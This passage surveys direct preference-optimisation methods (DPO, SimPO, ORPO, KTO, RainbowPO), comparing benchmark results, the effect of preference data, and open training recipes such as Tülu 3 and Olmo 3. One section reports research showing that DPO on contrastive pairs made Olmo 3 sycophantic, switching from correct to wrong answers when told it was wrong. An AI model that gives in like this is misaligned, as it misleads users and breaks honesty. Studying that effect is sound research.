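Adjusting for answer length can create a lead as well as remove one. Meng and colleagues' DPO and SimPO models trained on the ArmoRM pairs both won 47.5% of the raw comparisons. SimPO leads by 5.5 points only after the adjustment, because DPO's answers were about 13% longer. Whether SimPO is better here depends on how much a user minds the extra text.

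### ORPO with a separate SFT stage

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to remove these differences by giving every method the same pipeline and a similar search for good settings. Because ORPO normally combines SFT and preference training, they tested its preference term by itself, after an ordinary SFT stage. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback.

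| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO on the pretrained model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Adding an SFT stage did not improve ORPO as long as the SFT term stayed in the loss. Without that term, ORPO roughly matched DPO. For the original form of ORPO, $\lambda = 1$ worked best but was also the highest value tested, so a higher value, which gives the SFT term less influence, might have narrowed the gap.

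They also added a scale parameter $\beta$, which turns the preference term into $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\mathrm{OR})$. The original ORPO has $\beta = 1$. Tuning $\beta$ raised the length-controlled win rate by another 3.5 points in a larger experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, and by 7 points on TL;DR summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model.

The result is a better chat model, but the method is very different from the one Hong and colleagues proposed. It needs two stages, has one more setting to tune, and drops the term that may have preserved ORPO's performance in mathematics. The extra stage, SFT, can be short. Across the methods, preference training after SFT on 5–10% of the UltraChat conversations, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 examples, reached at least 95% of the score it reached after SFT on all of them.

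### Losses on pairs and on single responses

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses under the same SFT and tuning conditions. Four were pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between two responses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO), and four score each response separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, models trained with pairwise losses won 19.0–21.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, while those trained with single-response losses won 13.5–17.3%. The four pairwise losses also ranked highest on AlpacaEval 2, and the same split appeared on Mistral-7B. Whether the score was a log-ratio to the reference model or an odds ratio made no consistent difference.

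On a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups performed similarly. For TL;DR summaries, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90% and 93%, and the best of them was a single-response loss. An easy task can therefore make very different methods look equivalent.

An example shows why the two kinds of loss might behave differently. Suppose a policy gives the preferred response a score of 3 and the dispreferred one a score of 1. A pairwise logistic loss depends only on the gap of 2, so it is 0.13. One of the single-response losses in the study adds $-\log\sigma(3)$ for the preferred response and $-\log\sigma(-1)$ for the other, which comes to 1.36. Lowering both scores by 2 doesn't change the gap, so the pairwise loss stays at 0.13, but the single-response loss falls to 0.63.

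Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that single-response losses use some of the model's capacity on shifts like this one, which leaves less for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The DPO and SimPO losses do not change when the scores of both responses shift by the same amount. This allows likelihood displacement, but if Gorbatovski and colleagues are right, it may also help the two methods on chat benchmarks.

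They didn't test KTO, but one of their methods comes close. APO-Zero minimises

$$-\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

which, apart from a constant, is KTO's loss on a pair with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. It was the best of the single-response losses on Arena-Hard with Llama-3.1-8B, at 17.3% against DPO's 19.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap. So when pairs are available, there is little reason here to expect KTO to beat DPO on chat. The experiment has no bearing on unpaired feedback, KTO's main use.

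### Combining the components

If the methods differ in parts that can be separated, the best parts might work together. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding components to DPO and training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs each time.

| Training | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9 | 57.8 |
| With length normalisation | 44.3 | 61.4 |
| With a mixed reference model as well | 47.5 | 61.9 |
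| With an adjusted learning-rate warm-up as well | 48.5 | 63.4 |
| With contextual scaling as well (RainbowPO) | 51.7 | 63.9 |

Contextual scaling multiplies each pair's margin by a factor that is larger when the reference model's next-token predictions are more certain. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the full combination scored higher than the tuned SimPO, which scored 48.4%.

The effect of each component depends on which others are in use. Contextual scaling lowered the win rate by 0.7 points when added to plain DPO but raised it by 3.1 when added last. Choosing the training responses by rejection sampling, which favours those with higher rewards, raised the win rate by 1 point with plain DPO but lowered it by 1 point when combined with length normalisation. The standard error was about 0.8 points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Each new component also involved another search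 for settings, so the later versions had been tuned more than the first.

Length normalisation has the strongest support. Removing it from the full combination lowered the score by 6.0 points under one judge and 6.5 under the other. Removing the mixed reference model lowered the score by 1.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge but raised it by 0.7 with Llama-3-70B.

### How much the data matter

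Better labels can help more than a better loss. When Meng and colleagues switched from PairRM to ArmoRM for labelling, length-controlled win rates rose by 8 points for DPO, 11 for IPO and 10 for ORPO. Each of these gains exceeds SimPO's lead over DPO on either dataset. But KTO gained only 1 point, so the benefit depends on the method.

With better data, the gap between the leading methods, SimPO and IPO, shrank from 9 points to 7, but the range across IPO, KTO, ORPO, DPO and SimPO grew from 16 points to 20. Meng and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of method matters less when the data are good therefore holds only for the leaders.

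Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than its own. To test this, they removed the responses by stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what was left. SFT on the preferred responses lowered the model's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

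A simpler experiment shows the effect and its danger more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. It had learned that more headings were better but not how many to write, as the theory predicts when every label agrees.

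Geng and colleagues also tried the idea on Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its developers had strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, answer 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead had one small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, write every preferred response and a smaller one, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, write every dispreferred response, with no judge. After DPO on these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3's performance across 11 benchmarks.

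The preferred responses had to be nearly as good as the model's own. Above that threshold, the size of the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses mattered most. ORPO in its original form is probably a poor choice for such pairs because its SFT term trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.

Two sets of responses can differ in more than quality. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a later Ai2 model family that uses this technique for about half of its preference pairs. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

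The pairs contain no examples of a model giving in like this. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred responses, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the dispreferred ones. When Blank and colleagues trained only on pairs from these two models, the rate was 35%, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the labels.

KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. SFT on the preferred responses alone caused less than half of DPO's increase, so most of that increase came from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. The choice of models that wrote the responses affected sycophancy far more than the choice of direct method.

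### Published training recipes

DPO is still the usual choice in the best-documented open recipes. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024, and the table summarises four other recipes.

| Model | Stage before DPO | Preference data for DPO | Stage after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (2023) | SFT on UltraChat conversations | UltraFeedback | None |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | SFT | Responses from many models, scored by GPT-4o | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
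| OLMo 2 1B (2025) | SFT on a version of Tülu 3's data | A preference mix made for the model | Two stages of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (2025) | SFT | About 260,000 pairs from three sources | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |

Zephyr's training ended with DPO, whereas the later three use it as a middle stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows this order with the public OLMo 2 datasets. Its first reinforcement learning stage covers mathematics and precise instructions, and its second only mathematics. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), puts preference tuning between SFT and reinforcement learning for both its reasoning and chat models.

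The DPO stage has become elaborate, as Olmo 3's chat data show. According to Blank and colleagues, 125,000 pairs come from the two Qwen3 models. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the winners and losers from the answers of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the Qwen3 pairs alone. Sycophancy then stayed at about the same level through reinforcement learning, so a later stage doesn't necessarily undo what a model learned from DPO.

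*WildTrace* (2026) repeats the Olmo 3 DPO stage for one epoch, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 5$. That $\beta$ is 50 times Rafailov and colleagues' default, though it would be less extreme if the loss averaged over tokens, as SimPO's does. For the next stage, *WildTrace* trains Ai2's own DPO checkpoint with GRPO for 450 steps.

None of the four recipes in the table uses KTO, ORPO or SimPO. This may be partly because DPO performs close to the alternatives after careful tuning, and partly because SimPO did worse on mathematics. But Ai2 developed three of the four models, so the pattern may reflect one organisation's habits more than a general judgement of the methods.

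Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose whether they use a direct method, at what stage or on what data. A model's published weights don't show this either. When Meng and colleagues started from the instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in 2024, they could not tell whether those models had gone through SFT alone or the full RLHF pipeline.
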